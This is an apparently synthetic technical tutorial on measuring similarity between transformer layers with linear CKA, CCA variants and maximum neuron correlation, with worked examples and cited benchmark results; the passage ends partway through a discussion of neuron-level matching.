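# Comparing Transformer Layers with Linear CKA and Maximum Neuron Correlation

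## What is compared, and why no labels are needed

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. Researchers often ask whether two layers encode text in similar ways. The layers may be in the same model, in versions of one model before and after further training, or in models that different laboratories built from different data. Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) and maximum neuron correlation each measure this similarity with a single number. Linear CKA compares whole layers, while maximum neuron correlation compares their individual coordinates, or neurons. Neither method requires text labelled for grammar or meaning.

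Subtracting one list of activations from the other is not a useful way to compare them, because the lists may differ in length, and even when they don't, the seventeenth number in one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth in another. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of small models trained on artificial grammars, explains that two models can carry out the same computation with their coordinates in a different order or mixed together by a rotation.

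### Probing classifiers

One way around this problem is to use human labels. A probing classifier is a small model trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as each word's part of speech. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ on input $x$. Annotators supply a label $z$ for each input, and the researcher trains a classifier $g$ to predict $z$ from $f_l(x)$ without changing the language model. If $g$ scores well, the layer holds information from which a classifier can work out the label.

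That is useful for asking about one property in one layer, but it has two drawbacks for comparing layers. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) describe both in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, where they compare several models without labels. The first is that somebody has to decide which properties matter and then find or make labelled text for each. They mention an earlier study that trained probes on 16 linguistic tasks, which takes a lot of labelled data and still leaves out whatever those tasks do not cover.

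The other drawback is that probing compares layers only by their accuracy. Suppose a part-of-speech probe reaches 90% on both a layer of model A and a layer of model B. The two layers might arrange the words almost identically, or they might have little in common beyond allowing the same classification. Accuracy also depends on the probe. Belinkov describes an experiment by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels that a probe could only learn by memorising them. Non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, so some of their accuracy came from their own capacity to memorise rather than from the layer.

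### Comparing on the same inputs

Similarity analysis does not use labels. A researcher runs the same text through both models, records the activations, and computes a score from those activations alone.

The idea is older than language models, and neuroscience has a closely related method. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2008 comparison of a macaque's visual cortex with a human's as its worked example. The monkey data came from electrodes and the human data from a brain scanner, so the researchers had no list matching monkey cells to spots in the human scan, and they didn't need one. They showed both the same pictures, calculated how differently each brain responded to the two pictures in every pair, and compared the two tables of differences. Linear CKA compares layers in a very similar way.

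The drawback of working without labels is that a similarity score does not identify what the two layers share. A probe tests for a specified property, whereas the score reflects everything that varies across the inputs. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, point out that two models can score as highly similar because both encode which words a sentence contains, or because both encode what the words mean in combination. On ordinary text, the score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

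### Where the activations come from

Before a transformer does anything else, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a starting vector. From then on every token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains two sublayers, and both work by taking the current vector, computing something from it, and adding the result back:

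$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h \text{ and the vectors at other positions})$$

$$h'' = h' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(h')$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. In GPT-style models it draws on the current and earlier tokens; in models like Google's BERT it draws on later ones too. The feed-forward sublayer, also called the MLP, handles each position on its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

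$$\mathrm{FeedForward}(h) = g(hW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, typically to four times its length according to Elhage and colleagues. The nonlinear function $g$ then acts on each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ returns the result to the original length. Modern models also normalise vectors just before each sublayer, so the stream remains a plain sum. Early transformers normalised after each sublayer, so their stream is only approximately a sum.

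"The activations of a layer" can mean several things. The usual choice is the residual stream after the layer's second addition. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, which is a good reason to record it. *Unraveling Syntax* instead records the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers before the addition. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records 11 points per layer, including the queries, keys and values inside attention and the expanded vector inside the feed-forward sublayer. Two papers that report "layer similarity" may therefore have measured different objects. The difference matters most for the stream, because each layer only adds to what was already there, so neighbouring layers share most of their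 terms.

DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams per token instead of one. *GHC* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a formula for this design in which each sublayer receives a single weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to all of them in different proportions. Such designs usually have four streams or fewer. Anyone comparing such a model with an ordinary one has to choose between using the full set of streams and using the mixture that a sublayer receives, which has the same length as a single stream.

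The word "neuron" also has more than one meaning. In work on similarity, including that of Wu and colleagues, a neuron is any coordinate of the recorded activation vector. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for the outputs of $g$ in the feed-forward sublayer and call everything else a unit or a dimension. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) extends the term "neuron" to the query, key and value coordinates of attention. Here "neuron" has the broad sense, which is convenient for comparing layers, and "MLP neuron" has the narrow one. The distinction matters because $g$ acts on each MLP neuron separately, and the residual stream has no such step.

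### From text to an activation matrix

The recordings go into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. This is the activation matrix, written $X$ for one layer and $Y$ for the other. It has $n$ rows, and its number of columns, $d$, is the layer's width. Here is a tiny one, with four inputs and two neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | −1 |
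| Input 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Input 4 | −1 | −1 |

The researcher chooses what counts as an input, and this choice can shift the scores. Lee and colleagues make every token in every text a row, except padding. This works when the models split text into the same tokens, as two versions of one model normally do. Models from different families often split text differently. One may keep "unhappiness" whole where another splits it into three pieces, and then the token rows no longer line up. Wu and colleagues make each word a row and use the vector of its last piece. The last piece is a sensible choice in a GPT-style model because attention at that position has access to the earlier pieces. *DEPART* (2026) compares English sentences with their translations, where the mismatch is worse, so it averages the vectors over each sentence and makes each sentence a row.

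Widths may differ between the two matrices. In the set-up of Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought linear CKA to neural networks, $X$ and $Y$ have separate widths but the same $n$ examples. The rows must match one for one: row 3 of $X$ and row 3 of $Y$ have to come from the same input. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows how much hangs on this. Its models had each learned a single language, and its rows were pairs of words that translate each other. For the English and Spanish models the last layers scored 0.83 on CKA, where 1 is the maximum. With the rows shuffled, so that words met random partners, the score was 0.26. (It does not drop to zero because in a finite sample even unrelated tables overlap a little.)

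Before any scoring, each column is centred by subtracting its average, so that the neuron's activations sum to zero over the inputs. For example, a neuron with activations 11, 11, 9 and 9 has an average of 10, so centring gives 1, 1, −1, −1, the first column above. The 10 is the same for every input, so subtracting it preserves the differences between inputs. Centring differs from the normalisation inside a transformer, which in its classic form subtracts an average across the neurons of a single token, along a row instead of down a column.

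### Correlation between neurons

The dot product of two equally long lists is what one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. For the two columns of $X$ it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$. Its size depends on how large the entries are, and Pearson correlation removes that dependence. For two centred columns $a$ and $b$,

$$r(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$, the square root of its dot product with itself. The result runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two neurons rise and fall together in exact proportion, −1 when one falls as the other rises, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them. The two neurons of $X$ have correlation 0. A third neuron with activations 3, 1, −1 and −3 would have a dot product of 8 with neuron 1, lengths of about 4.47 and 2, and so a correlation of about 0.89.

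Correlation also makes the matching-rows rule easy to check by hand. Neuron 1 has correlation 1 with itself. If we swap inputs 2 and 3 in only one copy, that copy's activations change order from 1, 1, −1, −1 to 1, −1, 1, −1, and the correlation drops to 0, even though each input still has the same activation.

We can also take dot products between rows, which compare inputs instead of neurons. If we plot the four inputs with neuron 1 on one axis and neuron 2 on the other, they form the corners of a square. Inputs 1 and 4 are at opposite corners and have a dot product of −2, while inputs 1 and 2 are at adjacent corners and have a dot product of 0.

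### Which differences count

Rotating that square by 45 degrees moves input 1 from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), input 2 from (1, −1) to (0, −1.41), and the others likewise. Every entry in the table changes, but the distances and dot products between inputs stay the same. In any number of dimensions, a rotation turns the whole cloud of inputs about the origin without stretching it.

A similarity measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either matrix leaves the score the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes that researchers most often want to ignore. The table applies an example of each to input 2 of $X$.

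| Change to the activations | Input 2, (1, −1), becomes | What survives between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering: swap the two neurons | (−1, 1) | distances and angles |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (0, −1.41) | distances and angles |
| Uniform scaling: double everything | (2, −2) | angles, and distances up to a common factor |
| Translation: add 5 to neuron 1 | (6, −1) | distances |
| Stretching: multiply neuron 1 by 10 | (10, −1) | in general neither |

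Centring takes care of translation, whatever measure comes afterwards. Reordering is also uncontroversial for most purposes, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

Rotation is a harder case. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. On that view, residual streams that differ only by a rotation are equivalent. The argument fails for MLP neurons because $g$ acts nonlinearly on each coordinate separately, so rotating its output changes what the coordinates are. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a reason to expect single MLP neurons to mean something by themselves.

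Researchers have also disagreed about stretching. Raghu and colleagues, who proposed a measure that ignores most of it, argued that the next layer's weights could always undo a stretch, leaving the network unaffected. Kornblith and colleagues replied that stretching affects training even if it doesn't affect the finished network. They also found that networks trained from different random starts resemble each other in their largest directions of variation, which suggests that the amount of variation along a direction is worth keeping. Their reply seems right for trained networks, though it concerns what is useful to measure and doesn't refute the claim that the next layer could undo a stretch.

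Wu and Khosla argue that any single similarity score is ambiguous because it depends on the choice of measure and the choice of inputs. The inputs determine which distinctions can affect the score, and broadly sampled sentences differ mostly in topic. The measure determines which differences are ignored. A measure that is invariant to rotation gives $X$ and the rotated square a perfect score, while one that pairs neurons one by one does not.

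## Linear CKA: how it is computed and what it ignores

Linear CKA gives the square and the rotated square a perfect score because it does not pair up neurons. For each layer, it builds a table of how every input relates to every other input. It then compares the two tables.

### From activations to a score

Take a centred activation matrix $X$ and multiply it by its own transpose. The result, $XX^\top$, is the Gram matrix. It has one row and one column per input, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$. For the four inputs at the corners of the square it is

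$$XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2s on the diagonal are the squared lengths of the inputs, the −2s are for pairs of opposite corners, and the 0s are for pairs of adjacent corners. The table's size doesn't depend on the layer's width. A layer of 768 neurons and a layer of 4,096 both give an $n$-by-$n$ table if they processed the same $n$ inputs, so we can compare the two tables entry by entry.

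To do that, multiply each entry of $XX^\top$ by the matching entry of $YY^\top$ and add everything up. This is the ordinary dot product of the two tables, each unrolled into a list of $n^2$ numbers, and we write it $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle$. It grows with the size of the activations, so the last step divides by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

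The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

Skipping the centring can ruin the result. If we treat the two neurons of $X$ as two layers of width one, their correlation and their CKA are both 0. If we then add 10 to every activation of both and don't centre, every entry of both Gram matrices lies between 81 and 121, so the matrices are nearly the same and their cosine is 0.98. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) traces the uncentred cosine to a 2001 paper by Cristianini and colleagues, and credits *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) with showing how much centring matters in practice.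 We can centre either the activations beforehand or the Gram matrix afterwards, along both its rows and its columns. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that both methods produce the same result.

### The same number from neurons

The numerator has a second form, which comes from changing the order of addition. Write $x_a$ for column $a$ of $X$, the activations of one neuron over all inputs, and $y_b$ for column $b$ of $Y$. Then

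$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_a X_{ia}X_{ja}\Big)\Big(\sum_b Y_{ib}Y_{jb}\Big) = \sum_{a,b}\Big(\sum_i X_{ia}Y_{ib}\Big)\Big(\sum_j X_{ja}Y_{jb}\Big) = \sum_{a,b}(x_a\cdot y_b)^2$$

The left side compares inputs with inputs. The right side takes every neuron of one layer with every neuron of the other, squares their dot product and adds up, which is $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$. The same step applied to the denominator gives the formula that Kornblith and colleagues use:

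$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The score cannot fall below 0 because the numerator is a sum of squares. It reaches 0 only if every neuron of $X$ is uncorrelated with every neuron of $Y$.

The two forms give the same number but need very different amounts of memory. One of the experiments below uses 75,804 tokens, so a Gram matrix would have about 5.7 billion entries, whereas $Y^\top X$ for two layers of width 768 has about 590,000. Roschmann and colleagues put the memory needed for the neuron form at order $nd + d^2$, which grows linearly with the number of inputs. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, the Gram form needs less memory.

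### HSIC, the RV coefficient and other kernels

The word "kernel" in the name refers to any function that scores how alike two inputs are, of which the dot product is the simplest. Let $K$ and $L$ be the $n$-by-$n$ tables that two kernels produce for the two layers, and let $H$ be the matrix that does the centring. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

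where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal. Gretton and colleagues proposed it in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With dot products as the kernel it equals the squared covariance summed over all cross-layer pairs of neurons. CKA is HSIC with the scale divided out:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

When HSIC is computed with dot products, a value of zero rules out only linear relations. Suppose one layer's single neuron has activations 3, 1, −1, −3 and the other's has 4, −4, −4, 4. The second list is the square of the first minus 5, so the first determines the second, yet their dot product is 0, so linear CKA is also 0.

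A different kernel would pick that relation up. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i,x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, a small bandwidth makes the score depend on which inputs are close neighbours and much less on the overall layout. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that doubling all the activations leaves the score alone. They found that linear and RBF kernels mostly gave similar results and made the linear one their default. The RBF version also has no neuron form to fall back on, so the $n$-by-$n$ tables are unavoidable.

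Escoufier introduced linear CKA to statistics in the early 1970s as the RV coefficient, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, describe its use in ecology, neuroscience and food science, where researchers might compare tasters' descriptions of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines. They complain that the work on HSIC seems to have overlooked the RV literature, even though the two have much in common.

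According to that older literature, the CKA score is the square of the Pearson correlation when each layer has one neuron. The pair of neurons in the previous section with a correlation of 0.89 has a CKA of 0.80, and a correlation of 0.5 would give only 0.25. Josse and Holmes also warn that preprocessing changes what the coefficient measures. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance first makes the numerator a sum of squared correlations, so high-variance neurons lose their extra influence.

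### Weighting by variance, and the rivals of CKA

That extra influence is the main difference between linear CKA and the measures it displaced. To see it, describe each layer by its principal directions. The first is the direction in activation space along which the inputs vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For direction $i$ of $X$, let $u_i$ be the list of the inputs' positions along it, rescaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the sum of the squared positions before rescaling, which is proportional to the variance. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same things for $Y$. The Gram matrix of $X$ is then the sum of the tables $\lambda_i u_i u_i^\top$, and substituting this into the cosine gives

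$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Each term measures how similarly a direction in one layer and a direction in the other order the inputs, weighted by the product of the variances along those two directions.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses the same overlaps without the weights. It looks for the weighted mixture of $X$'s neurons and the weighted mixture of $Y$'s neurons that correlate best. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer runs out. If $X$ is the narrower layer, with width $d_X$, the average of the squared correlations works out as

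$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{d_X}\sum_{i,j}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

This measure gives equal weight to a direction that accounts for half of a layer's variance and one that accounts for a millionth. Some studies average the correlations instead of their squares.

Linear regression is an intermediate case. Its score is the share of variance in the neurons of $X$ explained by a linear fit on the neurons of $Y$. This score weights each overlap in the sum above by $\lambda_i$ and ignores $\mu_j$, so predicting $X$ from $Y$ generally gives a different score than the reverse.

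Two variants of CCA are also designed to give low-variance directions less weight. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first drop the lowest-variance directions of each layer, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then run CCA on the rest. They regarded most of the dropped directions as noise and had some evidence that a network needs few directions. In an image classifier with a 512-neuron layer, the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but takes a weighted average, with more weight on the mixtures that account for more of one layer's activations. SVCCA still weights the remaining directions equally, and PWCCA takes its weights from only one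 of the two layers.

### Stretching a neuron

The small matrix $X$ shows what the weights do. Its two neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, so its principal directions can be the neurons themselves, with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=4$. Let $Y$ be a copy of $X$ with the first column multiplied by 10. The square becomes a long thin rectangle, the overlaps between directions stay the same, and the variances become $\mu_1=400$ and $\mu_2=4$:

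$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{4\cdot 400 + 4\cdot 4}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{400^2+4^2}} = \frac{1616}{5.66\times 400.02} \approx 0.71$$

CCA gives 1 because any linear combination of neurons in one copy is also a linear combination of neurons in the other. A rotation, by contrast, leaves both CCA and CKA at 1. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, then $RR^\top$ is the identity, so $(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$ and the Gram matrix does not change. Reordering the neurons also leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies CKA's numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

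For $d$ directions of equal variance, stretching one of them by a factor $s$ gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s^2+d-1}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{s^4+d-1}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\quad\text{as } s\to\infty$$

The score never drops below 0.707 with two directions, but it can drop to 0.036 with 768, even though 767 of them are identical in the two layers. Stretching a direction has much less effect when it already holds nearly all the variance, as the first column of $Y$ does. If we stretch that column by another factor of 10, the CKA between $Y$ and the new matrix is above 0.9999. Large-variance directions can dominate the scores of real transformers in the same way, as a later section describes.

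Duplicating a neuron has a similar effect, even though it adds no information to the layer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated and redundant neurons, along with unequal scaling, among the things that change linear CKA. Adding one exact copy of neuron 1 to $X$ doubles the variance in that direction and lowers the score against the original to 0.95. Replacing neuron 1 with a hundred identical copies has exactly the same effect on linear CKA as stretching it by 10.

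Such changes barely affect CCA-family scores. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares layers with copies in which each neuron has its own scaling factor. CCA and PWCCA return exactly 1, while SVCCA returns 0.97 to 0.99 because rescaling changes which directions fall within its 99% variance threshold. All the correlations between a layer and its rescaled copy are 1, so PWCCA's weighted average of them is also 1. But rescaling changes the weights, which can change the layer's PWCCA score against a third layer, so Kornblith and colleagues don't class PWCCA as invariant. Raghu and colleagues found the same pattern in trained image networks, where batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. SVCCA scored the batch-normalised layers as nearly identical to the layers just before them.

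Such a change need not harm a network's performance. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a linear map into a trained image classifier and trained the map to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the classifier accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. So two layers can have a moderately low CKA and still work equally well as input to the rest of the network.

### Why not ignore every invertible map?

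Given such results, one might prefer a measure that ignores stretching. Rescaling all neurons to equal variance before computing CKA removes single-neuron stretches, but rotations then change the score. A measure that ignores both rotations and single-neuron stretches ignores every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), followed by a separate stretch of each coordinate, followed by another rotation.

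Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure $s$ that ignores every invertible linear map can fail to distinguish activation matrices when there are few inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ are two $n$-by-$p$ activation matrices, each with linearly independent rows, then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every third matrix $Z$. The rows can be independent only if the width $p$ is at least the number of inputs $n$.

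The proof constructs a map from $X$ to $Y$. If $X$ has fewer rows than columns, we add rows orthogonal to the existing ones until it is square, and do the same to $Y$. The resulting matrices $X'$ and $Y'$ are invertible, so $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible too, and $X'A=Y'$. The top $n$ rows of this equation are $XA=Y$. Invariance then gives $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

For example, a two-neuron layer's activations on three inputs form a triangle in the plane. Once two triangles are centred at the origin, some combination of stretching, shearing and rotating turns one into the other, so a measure that ignores all of these operations treats all triangles alike. Centring uses up one dimension, so with $n$ inputs this problem starts at a width of $n-1$, which is 2 here. Four inputs in the plane don't have it, because no linear map turns a square into an arbitrary four-sided figure.

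Plain CCA on two layers of width 4,096, with 2,000 sentences as the rows, would normally give a perfect score whatever the layers encoded. Using more rows solves the problem. This is easy when each token is a row but often impossible in image networks, and Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images. Linear CKA ignores rotations, but rotations preserve distances, so it can still distinguish triangles of different shapes formed by the inputs. With few inputs, however, the linear CKA score expected by chance is also high.

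### Matching layers between image networks

Kornblith and colleagues also tested how well the similarity measures work in practice. They trained 10 copies of a small 10-layer image classifier from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For each layer of one copy, they found the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score, and counted a success if both were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, which leaves nine candidates, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

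They then repeated the test on 10 transformers trained to translate English into German. Each model's encoder, the half that processes the English sentence, has 12 sublayers of equal width that alternate between attention and feed-forward. Guessing would match a sublayer correctly about 8% of the time. The inputs were the 75,804 tokens of 3,000 test sentences. The researchers recorded activations at four points in each sublayer: after normalisation, after a step that rescales each neuron by a learned factor, after the attention or feed-forward operation, and after the result is added to the residual stream. The table gives the percentage of layers or sublayers that each measure matched correctly.

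| Measure | Image networks | Transformer: normalisation | Transformer: rescaling | Transformer: sublayer output | Transformer: residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
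| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

On the image networks, linear CKA is almost perfect, and the CCA variants are at or near chance. PWCCA scored 11.1%, the same as a measure that always picked the same layer. PWCCA may have done roughly that, because CCA has more combinations of neurons to fit with in a larger layer, and the layers of these networks differ greatly in size. Linear HSIC, which has the same numerator as linear CKA but no normalisation, scored only 22.2%, so much of CKA's success comes from dividing by the two norms.

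### What carries over to transformers

The 99.3% result helped make linear CKA a standard tool, but linear CKA does not consistently beat CCA in the transformer results. It beats every CCA variant only after the rescaling step. At the sublayer output, it does worse than all of them. On the residual stream, where most studies of transformers record activations, it matches 73.6% of sublayers, compared with 95.2% for CCA with squared correlations, and only linear regression does worse.

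Two differences in the set-up probably explain most of the reversal. The transformer sublayers all have the same width, so none can be the best match just because it is wider. There are also tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the number of neurons in a sublayer, so the theorem about invertible maps does not apply. A token-level study of transformers can usually avoid the conditions under which CCA did badly in the image test. Layers are also hard to match in the residual stream, because neighbouring sublayers have so much in common there. The test counts choosing sublayer 6 instead of sublayer 5 as a failure, so linear CKA's score of 73.6% does not mean that its wrong choices were far from the correct sublayer.

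A later benchmark found the same split between images and text with different models. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran 24 similarity measures through six tests. One test checks whether similarity falls steadily as two layers of a network get further apart, and is scored by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. On the image network ResNet18, PWCCA scored 0.11 and linear CKA 0.87. On BERT, they scored 1.00 and 0.96, so the two measures order a transformer's layers about equally well. Across all six tests, linear CKA ranked first of the 24 on language models, eighth on image networks and eleventh on graph networks, so its good reputation in language work doesn't rest only on the 2019 experiment.

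After the rescaling step, linear CKA scores in the translation models form a checkerboard, with attention sublayers resembling other attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers resembling other feed-forward ones. The pattern recurs across the separately trained copies, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. CCA cannot detect this pattern because it ignores single-neuron scaling. Its scores are identical before and after the rescaling step, as the table's repeated 85.3 and 87.8 show.

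The choice of measure also matters when a study compares layers both within and between models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model, including the first and the last. Under linear CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. This is compatible with PWCCA's good results on the translation transformers. Every candidate layer there came from the other model, and a measure can rank those layers correctly while placing all of them too far away. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization mostly affects the low-variance directions, which CCA does not downweight. Their other tests were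 less favorable to CKA. When they deleted low-variance directions from BERT's layers, PWCCA tracked the resulting loss of probing accuracy better than CKA did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.75.

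## Maximum neuron correlation: how it is computed and whether neurons are the right unit

Maximum neuron correlation pairs each neuron in one layer with the most correlated neuron in the other, then averages the correlations of these pairs. Linear CKA, CCA and regression instead allow neurons to be combined linearly, so two layers can score highly on any of them without having a single pair of similar neurons.

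### The algorithm

The computation starts, as before, from two centred activation matrices with matching rows. Divide each column by its length and call the results $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$. The product $\hat X^\top \hat Y$ is then a table of Pearson correlations, with one row for each neuron of $X$ and one column for each neuron of $Y$. Drop the minus signs, keep the largest entry in each row, and average those entries:

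$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(X\to Y)=\frac{1}{d_X}\sum_{a=1}^{d_X}\;\max_{b}\;\lvert r(x_a,y_b)\rvert$$

For example, let layer A be the square from the earlier sections, with neurons 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, −1, 1, −1. Let layer B have the neurons 3, 1, −1, −3 and 4, −4, −4, 4, which also appeared earlier. The correlations are:

| | B1 | B2 | Largest in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| A2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

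The score from A to B is the average of the last column, 0.67. Both neurons of A have B1 as their partner, which the formula allows. B2 resembles neither neuron of A. This doesn't affect the score from A to B, but it lowers the score from B to A, which is the average of the largest entries in each column, 0.89 and 0, or 0.45.

The two directions can differ far more than this. Suppose A consists of 100 identical neurons, and B has one copy of that neuron and 99 neurons uncorrelated with it. The score from A to B is 1, and the score from B to A is 0.01. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without its direction.

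CKA's numerator uses almost the same table, but it sums the squared dot products of all pairs of neurons. Maximum correlation uses only the largest entry in each row, so a neuron with fifty good counterparts scores no higher than a neuron with one equally good counterpart.

### From image networks to transformers

The procedure comes from work on image classifiers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random starts. The copies had nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers wanted to know whether they had also learned the same features. For each neuron in a layer of one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another copy.

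In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had about 0.3. Some features thus had almost exact counterparts in the other network, while others had no single-neuron counterpart. The average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. Li and colleagues also repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same, so correlation seems adequate for those networks.

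In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to language. Their 18 models were LSTMs, a recurrent design common before transformers, with 500 neurons per layer. Fifteen translated English into one of five languages, and three reproduced the English input. For each neuron in the encoder's top layer, the researchers took the largest absolute correlation with any neuron in any of the other models. They used these values to rank the neurons within a model rather than averaging them into a score for the layer.

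They hypothesized that a neuron with counterparts in other models is likely to be important, and tested this by setting neurons to zero. Erasing the 50 top-ranked neurons of an English–Spanish model lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 or 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked neurons.

One of their examples also shows why the measure uses the absolute value of the correlation. A neuron in an English–Arabic model had positive activations on present-tense verbs and negative ones on past-tense verbs. Its closest counterparts in the three English–French models also distinguished tense, but with the signs reversed, so their correlations with it were −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48. In the models that only copied English, the strongest correlation was −0.33.

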